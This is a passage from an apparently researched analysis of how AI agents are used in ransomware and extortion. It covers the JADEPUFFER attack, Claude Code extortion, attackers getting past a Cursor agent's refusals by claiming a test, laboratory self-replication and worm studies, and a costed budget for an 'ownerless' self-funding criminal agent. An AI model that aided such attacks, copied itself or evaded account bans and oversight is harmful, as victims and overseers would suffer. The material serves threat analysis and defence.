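Anthropic calls this ransomware-as-a-service but lists only fixed prices and does not mention a share of the ransoms. A seller who charged only fixed prices would not have needed a leak site or a negotiation panel. Buyers would not have had the help that LockBit's affiliates got from its administrator.

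Anthropic banned the account. Unlike OpenAI's retirement of the models behind WolfGPT, the ban would not have disabled any copies already sold. But the seller would have been unable to repair the ransomware or produce a new version, at least until they found another account or model. Anthropic analysed the code and judged it capable, but did not say how many copies were sold or how many victims there were. The case shows that someone with little skill could make and advertise such a product, but not that criminals wanted to buy it.

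### Hype, fraud and short lives

Rapid7 warns that many smaller brands are rebranded public models or scams. Sellers often start again under a new name to escape a takedown or after failing their customers. Reports about the market can also mislead, since most come from companies that sell protection against it. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, by the security company ZeroFox, traces claims that well-known ransomware groups had "confirmed AI agent integration" to marketing material. It also cites research by the security firm Halcyon, which counted 38 posts mentioning AI on criminal forums and channels in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. These counts measure discussion of AI, not its use, and include some advertising.

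No published study has repeated Lin and colleagues' purchases with services sold in 2026, so the current rate of fraud is unknown. Their figure of five suspect services out of 14 may be too low, because it excludes products that worked badly and sellers who lied about what they were selling. Kriminal probably gives its customers real answers from a capable model, but its sellers misrepresent the source of those answers.

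Sellers also disappear quickly for reasons other than dishonesty. WormGPT's seller announced that the project was closing and blamed media pressure. The publicity had made the name valuable, but the seller could not stop others from using it, and Rapid7 now treats WormGPT as a general term for unrestricted AI. ZeroFox found such chatbots, including one called WormGPT 4, priced from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access. Lifetime plans suit sellers who might vanish within months, because buyers pay in advance.

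Sellers also compete with free alternatives. Some criminals use KawaiiGPT, which is free or nearly so, and others jailbreak a public model themselves. A wrapper is more convenient and perhaps puts some distance between the customer and the AI company, but customers can easily stop using it. LockBit's affiliates had more reason to stay because they depended on its administrator to decrypt their victims' files.

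### Whether anyone sells a packaged attack agent

The chatbots write text and code for a person to use. A packaged attack agent would carry out the intrusion itself, and the buyer would only have to name a target. As of 7 August 2026, ZeroFox had not seen one for sale on any dark-web forum or market it could reach. It had seen the components, mainly jailbroken chatbots and stolen access to commercial models.

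Of the products Trellix found, APEX AI comes closest to an autonomous agent. Its seller promises the exact commands for each step of an attack, but a person would still have to run them and deal with any problems. Kriminal's top tier includes four "agents", two of them called Phantom and Wraith. ThreatDown describes them as personas for different kinds of work, such as tracing money or inventing identities.

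ZeroFox thinks that packaged agents really are not for sale and that people able to build them keep them for their own use. It expects established ransomware groups to be cautious about using agents, because victims must believe that paying will get their files back, and early attacks by agents have made encryption mistakes. It admits that it would struggle to detect a tool that a group never advertised. Its finding is therefore good evidence of what an ordinary criminal could buy that summer, but weak evidence of what the most capable groups had.

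Later reports describe attackers building their own agents. In September 2026, Google reported that a suspected criminal had built one from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and had used it to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). Attackers also use free, open-source agent frameworks made for security testing. Anyone selling a packaged agent would have to find customers who could not set one up themselves, and offer enough support to make it worth paying for.

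## JADEPUFFER and other attacks carried out by AI agents

In late June 2026 an AI agent broke into a server, moved on to a company's database, encrypted part of it and left a ransom note. The cloud-security company Sysdig recorded the attack and believes it is the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Clark (2026) calls the attacker behind the agent JADEPUFFER. The agent did not save the decryption key, so paying the ransom would probably not have recovered the data.

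Other attackers have used agents to extort organisations with stolen data, speed up ransomware attacks and break into hundreds of websites, but in each case a person set the goal.

### The attack that Sysdig recorded

The attack involved two servers. The first ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and had a flaw for which a fix had been available since April 2025, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*. The agent got in through this flaw and searched the server for passwords and keys, including keys to commercial AI models. Its main target was the second server, a database server holding 1,342 configuration records, the settings that a company's programs need to find and connect to one another. The agent encrypted the records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding Bitcoin, then deleted whole databases. Clark counted more than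 600 distinct sets of commands.

Clark's best evidence that no person was typing is a repair that took 31 seconds. The agent had created an administrator account for itself, but the first login failed. Within 12 seconds it was testing two possible causes at once. It then deleted the faulty account and built another by a different method, and the next login worked. He argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the 15 lines of code. An ordinary script could have retried as fast, but it would have repeated the mistake.

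The commands also contained comments explaining why certain databases were worth deleting first. Language models routinely add such comments, while people rarely write them in code they will use once. All this makes it very likely that a model wrote the commands, but it doesn't rule out a person watching the agent and stepping in at slower moments.

The encryption went wrong because the agent generated a random key, displayed it once and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent could evidently read the output of its commands, since it used that output to correct its errors, so a copy of the key might survive in a log of the session. To recover the key, the attacker would have had to keep the log and know to look there. The agent wrote in a comment that it had already copied the deleted databases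 to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

The payment address is doubtful too. It is a standard example address that appears throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so a language model would have seen it many times in training. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and someone has always moved the money on immediately. Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, in which case a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger with no connection to the attack. The attacker may instead control the address, but this seems less likely because so many people have copied it as an example.

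### What people chose

Clark told CyberScoop that a human "still set up and pointed the operation". According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that person chose the victim and provided the servers that controlled the attack and were meant to store the stolen data.

Somebody probably also supplied the agent's access to the database. The agent logged in with the database's most powerful account, and Sysdig did not see it find the password. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. If so, the agent did the work of a human affiliate who buys a login from an access broker. Clark's description of the attack as "end-to-end" therefore covers the steps after someone had picked the target and possibly obtained the password.

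### Better ransomware three weeks later

On 20 July Sysdig reported that JADEPUFFER had returned to the same Langflow server with a much better tool, a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE (Clark 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). ENCFORGE encrypts about 180 types of file, many of which hold AI models or the data used to train them. Clark estimates that rebuilding one company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000, and more if the training data was on the same machine.

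When the ransomware did not download properly, the agent again worked around the failure, writing and correcting scripts for five minutes and 24 seconds until it had another way to run the program.

ENCFORGE also fixed the problem with the key. It encrypts each run's key with a public key built into the program, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, so the attacker could in principle restore a victim's files. The new note gave no Bitcoin address and told victims to email for payment instructions, which would also avoid sending ransoms to a stranger. Both changes suggest that the attacker learned from the first attempt or from Sysdig's published account of it. Clark does not establish whether a person or a model wrote ENCFORGE.

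The email address matched the one in the first note, which is the main reason to think the same attacker was responsible. Sysdig found no leak site and no sign that the attacker had stolen data, so JADEPUFFER was relying on encryption alone. Most ransomware groups also threaten to publish stolen data.

### How far to trust one company's account

The Decoder points out that neither the victim, the police nor any other security firm has confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting attacks like it. Sysdig published the commands and their timings, so other specialists can judge whether a model wrote them, but they cannot check what happened to the victim, whom Sysdig has not named.

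Clark's account also suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy for observing attackers, although he does not call it one. He mentions text "planted" for the agent to read and a file captured inside a "jail", and the server still had the flaw when JADEPUFFER came back. If it was a decoy, Sysdig would have been able to watch the agent closely there, and ENCFORGE would have destroyed nothing of value. The database server was a separate machine, and Sysdig based its account of the damage there on the commands it captured. The figure of 1,342 records comes from the agent's own ransom note.

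*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who thinks much of the coverage left out the person behind the agent. He considers that person unskilled because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key or that the ransom would reach them.

Clark draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts, arguing that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. The first attack supports his claim about breaking in and destroying data, but it failed as extortion because the attacker had nothing to sell and probably no way to be paid. ENCFORGE weakens Walton's description of the attacker as an amateur, but it is only evidence of what the attacker had three weeks later.

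### Extortion with Claude in 2025

An earlier extortionist avoided the problem of lost keys by not encrypting anything. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

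The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Within those limits, Claude helped choose how to enter each network and which data to take. It read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited exact budget figures and the regulations each victim might have broken. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Claude also wrote "profit plans" for the stolen data, which compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

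Anthropic could see the sessions, so its evidence of what the model did is more direct than Sysdig's. But the notes and plans it published are simulated examples, and it did not report whether anyone paid. The case shows that an agent can prepare an extortion demand, but without payment data it is impossible to know whether the demands were well judged.

### A prototype that costs 70 cents

In the same year, researchers at New York University tested in a laboratory whether a language model could run ransomware without human direction. For *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a program that contained plain-language instructions instead of malicious code. Once on a machine, the program prompted a language model to write the code it needed, ran that code and prompted the model for corrections if something failed.

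Researchers tested the program on three simulated machines (a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller) using two freely downloadable models. The program had to list the files, pick out the sensitive ones, decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write a ransom note.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files it identified | 63% | 69% |
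| Chosen files on which the attack worked | 90% | 96% |
| Encryption that followed the standard | 1 of 8 cases | Every case |

The last row matters most for extortion. The smaller model's files looked properly encrypted, but most had small errors, such as bytes in the wrong order. Raz and colleagues say a decryption tool could account for most of these errors. In rare cases the files would be lost or the encryption would be weak.

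A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers price at about 70 cents. That figure covers one machine that the attacker has already entered, and the prototype did not have to hide from security software, spread through a network, negotiate or collect a payment. Raz and colleagues argue that such low costs would make small victims worth extorting. This is plausible for the technical work, but an attacker with thousands of small victims would also have to negotiate with them and restore their files.

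### Agents working for ransomware groups

The cases that use established ransomware methods look less dramatic. In spring 2026, hackers from a new gang called Aur0ra used the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, during break-ins at seven companies. The security firm Gambit found 28 of their chat sessions on a server the gang had left open to the internet. Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, describes a person giving short orders and the agent carrying them out or suggesting what to try next. The agent refused a few times, but the hacker usually got round this by starting again and insisting the attack was a test.

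Eyal Sela, an expert at Gambit, guessed that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. An affiliate who became 50% faster could attack 30 companies a year instead of 20, unless finding victims and negotiating with them held him back.

That September, an attacker using ransomware from the 3AM group targeted schools in Britain. 3AM runs an ordinary affiliate programme, and the ransomware was conventional. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* reports that the security firm Bitdefender inferred from the commands that the attacker was using an AI agent. When one command failed, the attacker repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, altered it slightly 49 seconds later and had completely rewritten it 47 seconds after that. Other commands contained details that contradicted a product's manual, as if a model had written them from memory.

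Bitdefender thinks a person picked the objectives and left the repetitive work to the agent. Its evidence is indirect, because it did not see the agent's instructions. However, a second firm, Huntress, also observed the attack and reached a similar conclusion. Huntress said it had seen the same behaviour in several ransomware intrusions that year. The 3AM case therefore has outside support, which JADEPUFFER lacks, but the claim it supports is more modest.

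### Break-ins in bulk

An attacker who used Cairn, a free platform on which AI agents keep trying to solve a problem until they succeed or give up, left far more of the work to the agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen copies of Cairn that criminals had set up and left publicly visible online. Reuters reviewed the data from the busiest copy, and The Business Times published its account as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* (2026).

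From 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops. The agents broke into more than 100 of them. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. Victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja.

Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. The figure was not taken from a bill, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. Buyers paid far more for access to a network in 2026, an average of $439, but the two kinds of access differ. A login to a company's internal network can lead to a large ransom, while SharkNinja said that its affected site held only product support information. Fagerland thought the hacker wanted lasting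 access to shopping and payment systems. Reuters could not determine how much data the agents took.

About 10% of the attempts succeeded, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET. At about $4 per attempt, an attacker can afford nine failures for every success. A human hacker who spent a day on each site would need more than three years to try 1,200 sites.

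A spying campaign on the same platform breached a higher share of its targets. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 19 targets in August and September, and that the attackers breached 10 of them. In at least one case somebody had given the agent passwords in advance, so the two rates are hard to compare. The Chinese models used in the campaign did not refuse any of the work.

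Fagerland and Unit 42 disagree about how good the agents were. Unit 42 thinks the agents increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, since they exploited familiar weaknesses. Fagerland was impressed by agents that gave up on a well-defended site, found a neglected system belonging to the same company and spent hours getting in through that. Both can be right, because a human attacker with 1,200 targets would not have time to work so patiently on ordinary weaknesses.

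Researchers learned of Aur0ra and the Cairn attackers because both had left their own systems exposed, and of the 2025 extortionist because Anthropic could read his sessions. Attackers who protect their servers and run their own models would leave much less evidence, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

### Which jobs AI has done

Conti had separate departments for many of the jobs in a ransomware business. AI has now done some of these jobs, although the best evidence for some of them comes from criminals or spies who were not involved in ransomware.

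Writing malware is the most common malicious use of AI. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% had used AI to make tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so the percentage is weak evidence about criminals in general.

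The strongest evidence on testing is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a group of Russian spies whose agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If they did, the agents altered the malware and tried again until it went undetected. Conti's testers and crypters repeated the same work every few hours. The spies' agents also registered web addresses and set up the servers for the group's fake emails, while people mostly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. Ransomware attackers seem to be moving the same way. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that someone linked to ransomware had used AI to build a similar testing system.

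Anthropic also found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, using Claude to collect ways into companies. One automated system downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another case, AI agents carried out nearly all of an attack that stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

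| Job | Best evidence | How reliably AI did it | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic's British seller made ransomware that they seemed unable to write alone | Varied with the model in Raz and colleagues' tests | Choose the product, find buyers |
| Tester | Russian spies' agents rebuilt malware until security products missed it | Well enough for live use, but with no published success rate | Improve the agents' instructions |
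| Administrator | The spies' agents set up web addresses and servers | Well enough for live use | In JADEPUFFER's case, provide the servers |
| Access broker | Cairn agents broke into more than 100 websites | About one attempt in ten | Choose targets, sell or use the access |
| Affiliate | JADEPUFFER's agent went from break-in to ransom note | Finished the attack but lost the key | Choose the victim, probably supply a password |
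| Negotiator | Claude set demands and wrote notes in the 2025 extortion case | Unknown, because Anthropic reported no payments | Possibly all the bargaining |
| Recruiter | Indirect: North Korean workers used Claude to get remote jobs | Well enough to be hired | Find, vet and vouch for affiliates |
| Launderer | Indirect: a criminal used Claude to build a service selling false identities | Unknown | Move the money and cash it out |

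The last two rows are weak evidence in either direction. The North Koreans were applicants, and a model that helps someone pass an interview is not necessarily good at spotting a police officer who is trying to pass one. False identities would help a launderer open accounts at exchanges that check their customers, but moving the money is a separate task. Criminals may be using AI both to screen applicants and to launder money in ways that nobody has described.

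Agents have done best at tasks where they can tell immediately whether they made a mistake. A login works or fails within seconds, and a security product either flags a file or does not. JADEPUFFER's agent repaired its login because it received an error. Losing the key produced no error, and the agent went on to the ransom note. Negotiators, recruiters and launderers get results days or months later, from people who may be lying. An agent can't improve by trying 600 times in an afternoon if each attempt uses up a victim or an affiliate.

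### Why an extortionist has to restore data

A victim without a good backup who pays a ransom is buying a chance of getting the files back. The victim should pay no more than *q* × *V*, where *q* is the chance of recovery and *V* is the value of the files. For files worth $200,000 to a company, the limit is $180,000 if the company believes that the attacker restores files nine times in ten, and $60,000 if it believes that the attacker does so three times in ten.

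Future victims also learn from earlier ones whether paying works. Suppose a group attacks 100 companies a month and 28 pay the 2025 median of $59,565, for a total of about $1.67 million. If word spreads that its decryption fails and only 20 pay, the group loses about $477,000 a month. Restoring the files of all 28 paying victims would be worth it if it cost less than about $17,000 per victim. It usually costs far less, so a group that plans to stay in business has a strong reason to do it properly.

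The argument is weaker for an attacker with no reputation to protect. JADEPUFFER's first victim had no track record to check and might have paid for a key that no longer existed. A careful victim would have asked for a sample file first, as LockBit's victims did, and the attacker could not have provided one. By the second ransom note, the attacker had improved the encryption but kept the same email address. Anyone who searched for that address could find Sysdig's conclusion that paying would not have helped, which gave later victims a reason not to trust the attacker.

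If attackers change names after each attack, victims can't tell them apart and will judge them all by the average. If unreliable agents became common, victims would have reason to pay every group less, including those that do restore files. Each unreliable attacker would bear only a small part of that loss, much as the affiliate who attacked Colonial Pipeline bore only a small part of the trouble he caused ransomware groups.

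A tired affiliate might mishandle one victim's key and get the next one right, but an agent that reuses faulty code would fail every victim until somebody noticed, probably a victim who had already paid. This is simple to fix because ransomware developers have known for years how to store keys safely, and an attacker can give an agent a tested program instead of having it write its own encryption. JADEPUFFER appears to have done this within three weeks, so lost keys look like a problem of early attempts. Fixing damaged files and helping victims whose decryption tools have failed are harder, and LockBit's human administrator often did both badly.

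An extortionist can also skip encryption and only threaten to publish the data, as the criminal who used Claude did in 2025. An agent then has no key to lose, but it must have a copy of the data. If JADEPUFFER's agent was wrong that it had copied the databases before deleting them, the agent's owner could neither return the data nor publish it.

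## Whether an ownerless agent could pay for itself

Somebody provided the servers that controlled JADEPUFFER's attacks, and the hacker who targeted 1,200 websites with Cairn used an estimated $5,000 worth of AI models. An ownerless agent would have to get its own servers and AI models. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sovereign" for an agent that can keep itself running without any human help. The term is slightly wider than "ownerless", because a self-sovereign agent might still send part of its earnings to the person who built it.

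### From sponsored to self-funding

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money, and can stop it by cutting these off.

At the second, the agent has its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It would normally hold cryptocurrency, because a wallet needs only a secret key, whereas a bank wants to see a customer's identity documents. The condition for breaking even is

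expected income ≥ model use + other software services + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

An agent at this level can have plenty of money and still stop working if its hosting company closes its account. An agent at the third level rents new servers and copies itself onto them, so some copy keeps running as long as new ones start faster than others can shut the old ones down. An agent at the fourth level also changes its own methods when platforms and markets change.

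Most of these abilities have precedents, but in different systems. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, managed a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Spore.fun let agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind had a single source of income, usually a meme coin (a cryptocurrency people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble). Some companies that sell access to models or rent out servers accept cryptocurrency.

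The evidence on earnings is thin. One developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI company, says agents using one of its models cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week without a break. An agent with those earnings and costs would clear about $32 a week, but the figures come from different agents, and the developer may have done some of the work himself. In a 2025 test on real freelance projects, AI agents completed 2.5% to the required standard. Newer models would probably do better.

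Nobody has shown all of this working together in one agent for long. Qu and colleagues argue that it is a near-term possibility, but concede that agents' errors still build up over long tasks and that agents often get worse when they try to improve themselves. They also argue that an agent told only to make money might turn to crime because it pays better, though they give no example of an agent that has done so.

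### Hiring people for the rest

An agent can't collect cash or turn up at a meeting. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that it could hire people to do these things through freelance websites like Fiverr and Upwork. RentAHuman, a newer site, was built for AI agents to post jobs for people. In one listing, an agent asked for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

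Krook points out that the people hired might not know they were helping with a crime, and that their legal responsibility probably depends on what they knew. This had already worked for a while at Conti, where some programmers did not know what they were building.

The agents Krook describes get a bank card or login from a user. An ownerless agent would need its own account, or a site that accepted cryptocurrency and made few checks on its users. RentAHuman relies on cryptocurrency, but Krook finds its operation opaque, and some users call it a scam. An agent can post a job there, but nobody has shown one putting together a criminal team.

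Hired people would also be a risk to the agent. Someone paid to turn $5,000 of its coins into cash could keep the money, and the agent would have little way to punish him. If the police caught him, he could tell them where the coins came from, though he might be the only person they could charge.

### A month's budget

Suppose that an ownerless agent sells a criminal service to 100 customers at $50 a month. It runs an open-weight model on a rented graphics processor (GPU). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rent of $1 to $2 an hour for a GPU that can run a fairly small but capable model. For hosting, the budget uses the $960 that Carter, a Conti employee, once requested for servers, subscriptions and renewals. The last two costs in the budget are assumptions.

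| Item | Basis | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 customers at $50 | $5,000 |
| Model use | One GPU for 720 hours at $1.50 | −$1,080 |
| Hosting | Carter's request | −$960 |
| Replacing seized accounts | Two at $250 each (assumed) | −$500 |
| Losses in cashing out | 15% of income (assumed) | −$750 |
| **Surplus** | | **$1,710** |

Doubling any one of the costs would still leave a surplus of at least $630, but losing half the customers would result in a loss of $415. Each customer brings in $42.50 after cash-out losses, so the agent needs 60 customers to cover its other costs. The result depends mainly on the number of customers, which the agent has less control over than its spending.

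A takedown would therefore cost much more than the $250 for a new account. After the booter seizures of December 2022, the reopened sites drew only 20 to 25% of their earlier visits. If the agent kept the same share of its customers, it would lose about $1,500 to $1,700 a month, and a good month's surplus would cover roughly one bad month. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the number of booter attacks recovered within weeks, which suggests that paying customers come back more readily than visitors.

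Running a larger model that needs two faster GPUs would cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. The agent would then need between 120 and 170 customers to break even.

The surplus also limits how fast the agent can multiply. If each copy needs about $2,540 to start, enough for a month's costs, the agent could pay for a new one roughly every six weeks. Each copy would then have to find its own 100 customers. If copies lasted less than six weeks on average, they would eventually die out. Storing a backup would be much cheaper, but a backup earns nothing until something starts it.

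The budget would be very different if the agent collected ransoms. An affiliate's 80% share of the median ransom in 2025, less the same 15%, is about $40,500, enough to cover the agent's other costs for 16 months. The danger is that the agent runs out of money before its first victim pays. Suppose it can make one ransom demand a month and has enough money for three months. If 28% of victims pay, as in 2025, there is a 37% chance that none of the first three will pay (0.72³). If only 10% pay, because the agent has no record of restoring files, the chance is 73%.

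In either case, somebody has to pay for the first month. That payment could lead investigators to the person who launched the agent.

### An agent that ran on other people's models

The agent has fixed costs of $2,540 a month, of which $2,040 goes to model use and hosting. It could avoid much of that $2,040 by stealing computing power.

In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec caught an agent designed to do this, using a honeypot that looked like an AI model left open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers sent the honeypot their agent's entire instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to look for new targets, break in, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without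 asking a person for approval. A setting the attackers called "Skynet" was meant to keep it infecting machines on its own.

A day later, a request from another address contained a script for installing software that mines Monero, a cryptocurrency LockBit also accepted. With income from mining, the agent would not have needed customers or ransoms. Symantec said the design could sustain itself, with each break-in able to pay for the next (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*).

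The honeypot did not run any of the attackers' tools, so Symantec knows what the agent was supposed to do but did not see it succeed, and the number of victims is unknown. The agent also had human operators, who used strangers' models to save money, hide their identity and keep AI companies from banning their accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). They presumably kept the coins too. To work without them, the agent would have to control the wallet and recover by itself when something broke.

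Other security firms have seen similar thefts. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers ran agents on hijacked AI services and aimed them at other organisations. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who used stolen AI computing power that June to build agent tools for attacks. All three firms sell protection against such attacks, but their accounts agree. Symantec's honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people or programs looking for exposed models or testing stolen keys and exposed settings.

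### Copying in the laboratory

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether models could, when told to, break into a test server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model doing the work | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
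| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight, on one GPU | — | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their companies keep the weights private, so they copied an open-weight model. The Qwen model did copy itself, and in one test it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

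The researchers had given each target a single, fairly easy flaw, no defences and a GPU powerful enough for the model. Few servers on the internet have such a GPU, and Air and colleagues expect finding ones an agent can break into to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Speed would be less of a problem, since a copy took 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure cited in the paper. At an hour per attempt and a one-in-three success rate, a single agent could make about 80 copies in ten days if it had enough suitable targets.

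These tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. Air and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported no case of a model trying to do so spontaneously in its evaluations, although models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have seen models try under pressure, for example when told that they would be replaced.

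Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm, which is malware that spreads from one machine to another by itself. Infected machines with a GPU ran an open-weight model, and the other infected machines sent their prompts to those machines. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common security weaknesses. It spread to an average of 61.8% of the network.

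Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing and that AI companies could not stop such a worm by closing accounts. The first claim leaves out what the attacker would lose if the worm were discovered. They deliberately did not teach the worm to hide, so their results do not show how long it would last on a defended network. Neither experiment required the AI to earn money.

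### Why a thief needs fewer customers

If the agent in the budget could steal its computing power and hosting, its only remaining cost would be the $500 for seized accounts, and it would need 12 customers instead of 60. If it also mined cryptocurrency on stolen machines, it might need none.

Customers would also expose the agent to police infiltration. Lumma's developer had to accept that risk because subscriptions were his income. An agent that only needed to keep running would be safer without customers, and it would not depend on their payments.

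Stolen access, however, soon stops working, as Jet Night's outages show, so the agent would have to keep breaking in. Every victim who noticed would have a reason to look for it, while the owner of a rented server has less reason to look closely as long as the agent pays its bills.

The agent would need money for things that are hard to steal, such as the cooperation of a hired person. Mining may bring in less than selling stolen model access, which Google expects criminals to prefer, so to earn more, the agent might sell the computing power it could not use itself. It would not depend on these customers to survive, so it could drop them whenever they became dangerous.

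### Objections and replies

An ownerless agent would depend on people for cash, hosting and accounts, and cloud companies could close its accounts. Qu and colleagues argue that the agent could spread itself across several companies and countries and pay in cryptocurrency. They think companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out. This is a fair answer to whether one could ever exist, but it is less convincing about whether one could support itself, because the agent would lose customers as well as money each time a company closed one of its accounts.

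Cryptocurrency is also less safe than the argument assumes. No bank can close the agent's wallet, but the agent has to keep a usable copy of the key somewhere. Police who copied its server could find the key and take the money. The FBI recovered most of the ransom Colonial Pipeline paid once it had the private key.

Agents also make mistakes that they can't repair. Cisco Talos' *its not personal its just business* says that a person has to step in when a criminal's AI goes wrong. Qu and colleagues say that an agent could test changes to its own code and undo those that fail, but they also list reliable self-repair as an unsolved problem. JADEPUFFER's agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds but never noticed that it had lost the victim's key. An ownerless agent with the same fault might keep losing keys until victims stopped paying.

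Another objection is that an ownerless agent would need an open-weight model to avoid account bans, and these lag behind the best commercial models. In tests by Air and colleagues, the best open-weight model matched GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often. Guan and colleagues, however, found that good supporting software made up for much of a small model's weakness. Their worm exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

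The lag matters less against neglected websites and unprotected servers, because attacking them does not require the best model. The Cairn agents made progress by working patiently on ordinary weaknesses. Companies that use stronger models to find and fix their own flaws would be harder to attack. The lag would probably push an ownerless agent towards small, badly defended victims, who can pay less.

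It is also unclear why a criminal would give up control of a profitable agent. Qu and colleagues argue that a more independent agent is harder for any one platform to shut down, so it may earn its developer more in the long run, and that some people might release one as an experiment, as Bitcoin's creator did. But a developer can make an agent harder to shut down without giving up its wallet, and Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developers or pay them a kind of tax.

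### Whether anyone has found one

Four web searches and one news search on 4 December 2026 found no agent shown to lack a human operator or developer, let alone one selling a criminal service. This is weak evidence that no such seller exists, because the search terms related to Symantec's agent and LLMjacking rather than specifically to ownerless sellers, and the searches did not cover dark-web sites, where such a seller would be most likely to advertise.

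Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, also refer to the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents. In one of the largest searches of criminal forums, Dupont and colleagues asked a security company's search tool how members discussed AI and its malicious uses. It returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 after reviewing summaries. They were studying what people thought of AI, so they might not have noticed if a seller was an AI.

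Honeypots can help identify AI agents by their behaviour. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes decoy servers that used planted instructions and response times to tell AI attackers from other attackers. In about three months, the servers recorded 8 possible agents among 8,130,731 attempts. Agents have become far more capable since then, and attackers now use them much more openly.

Such methods can suggest that a model is typing, but they don't show whether anyone controls it. To find that out, investigators would probably have to seize the agent's server and trace its money. Even then, they could miss a person who holds another copy of the wallet's key but never uses it.

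## Why customers would sustain, control or betray an AI provider

An ownerless agent that rented its computing power would need about 60 customers to cover its costs. Nobody has found such an agent yet, so the best guide to how its customers would behave is how criminals have treated their human partners.

### How criminal partners have cheated one another

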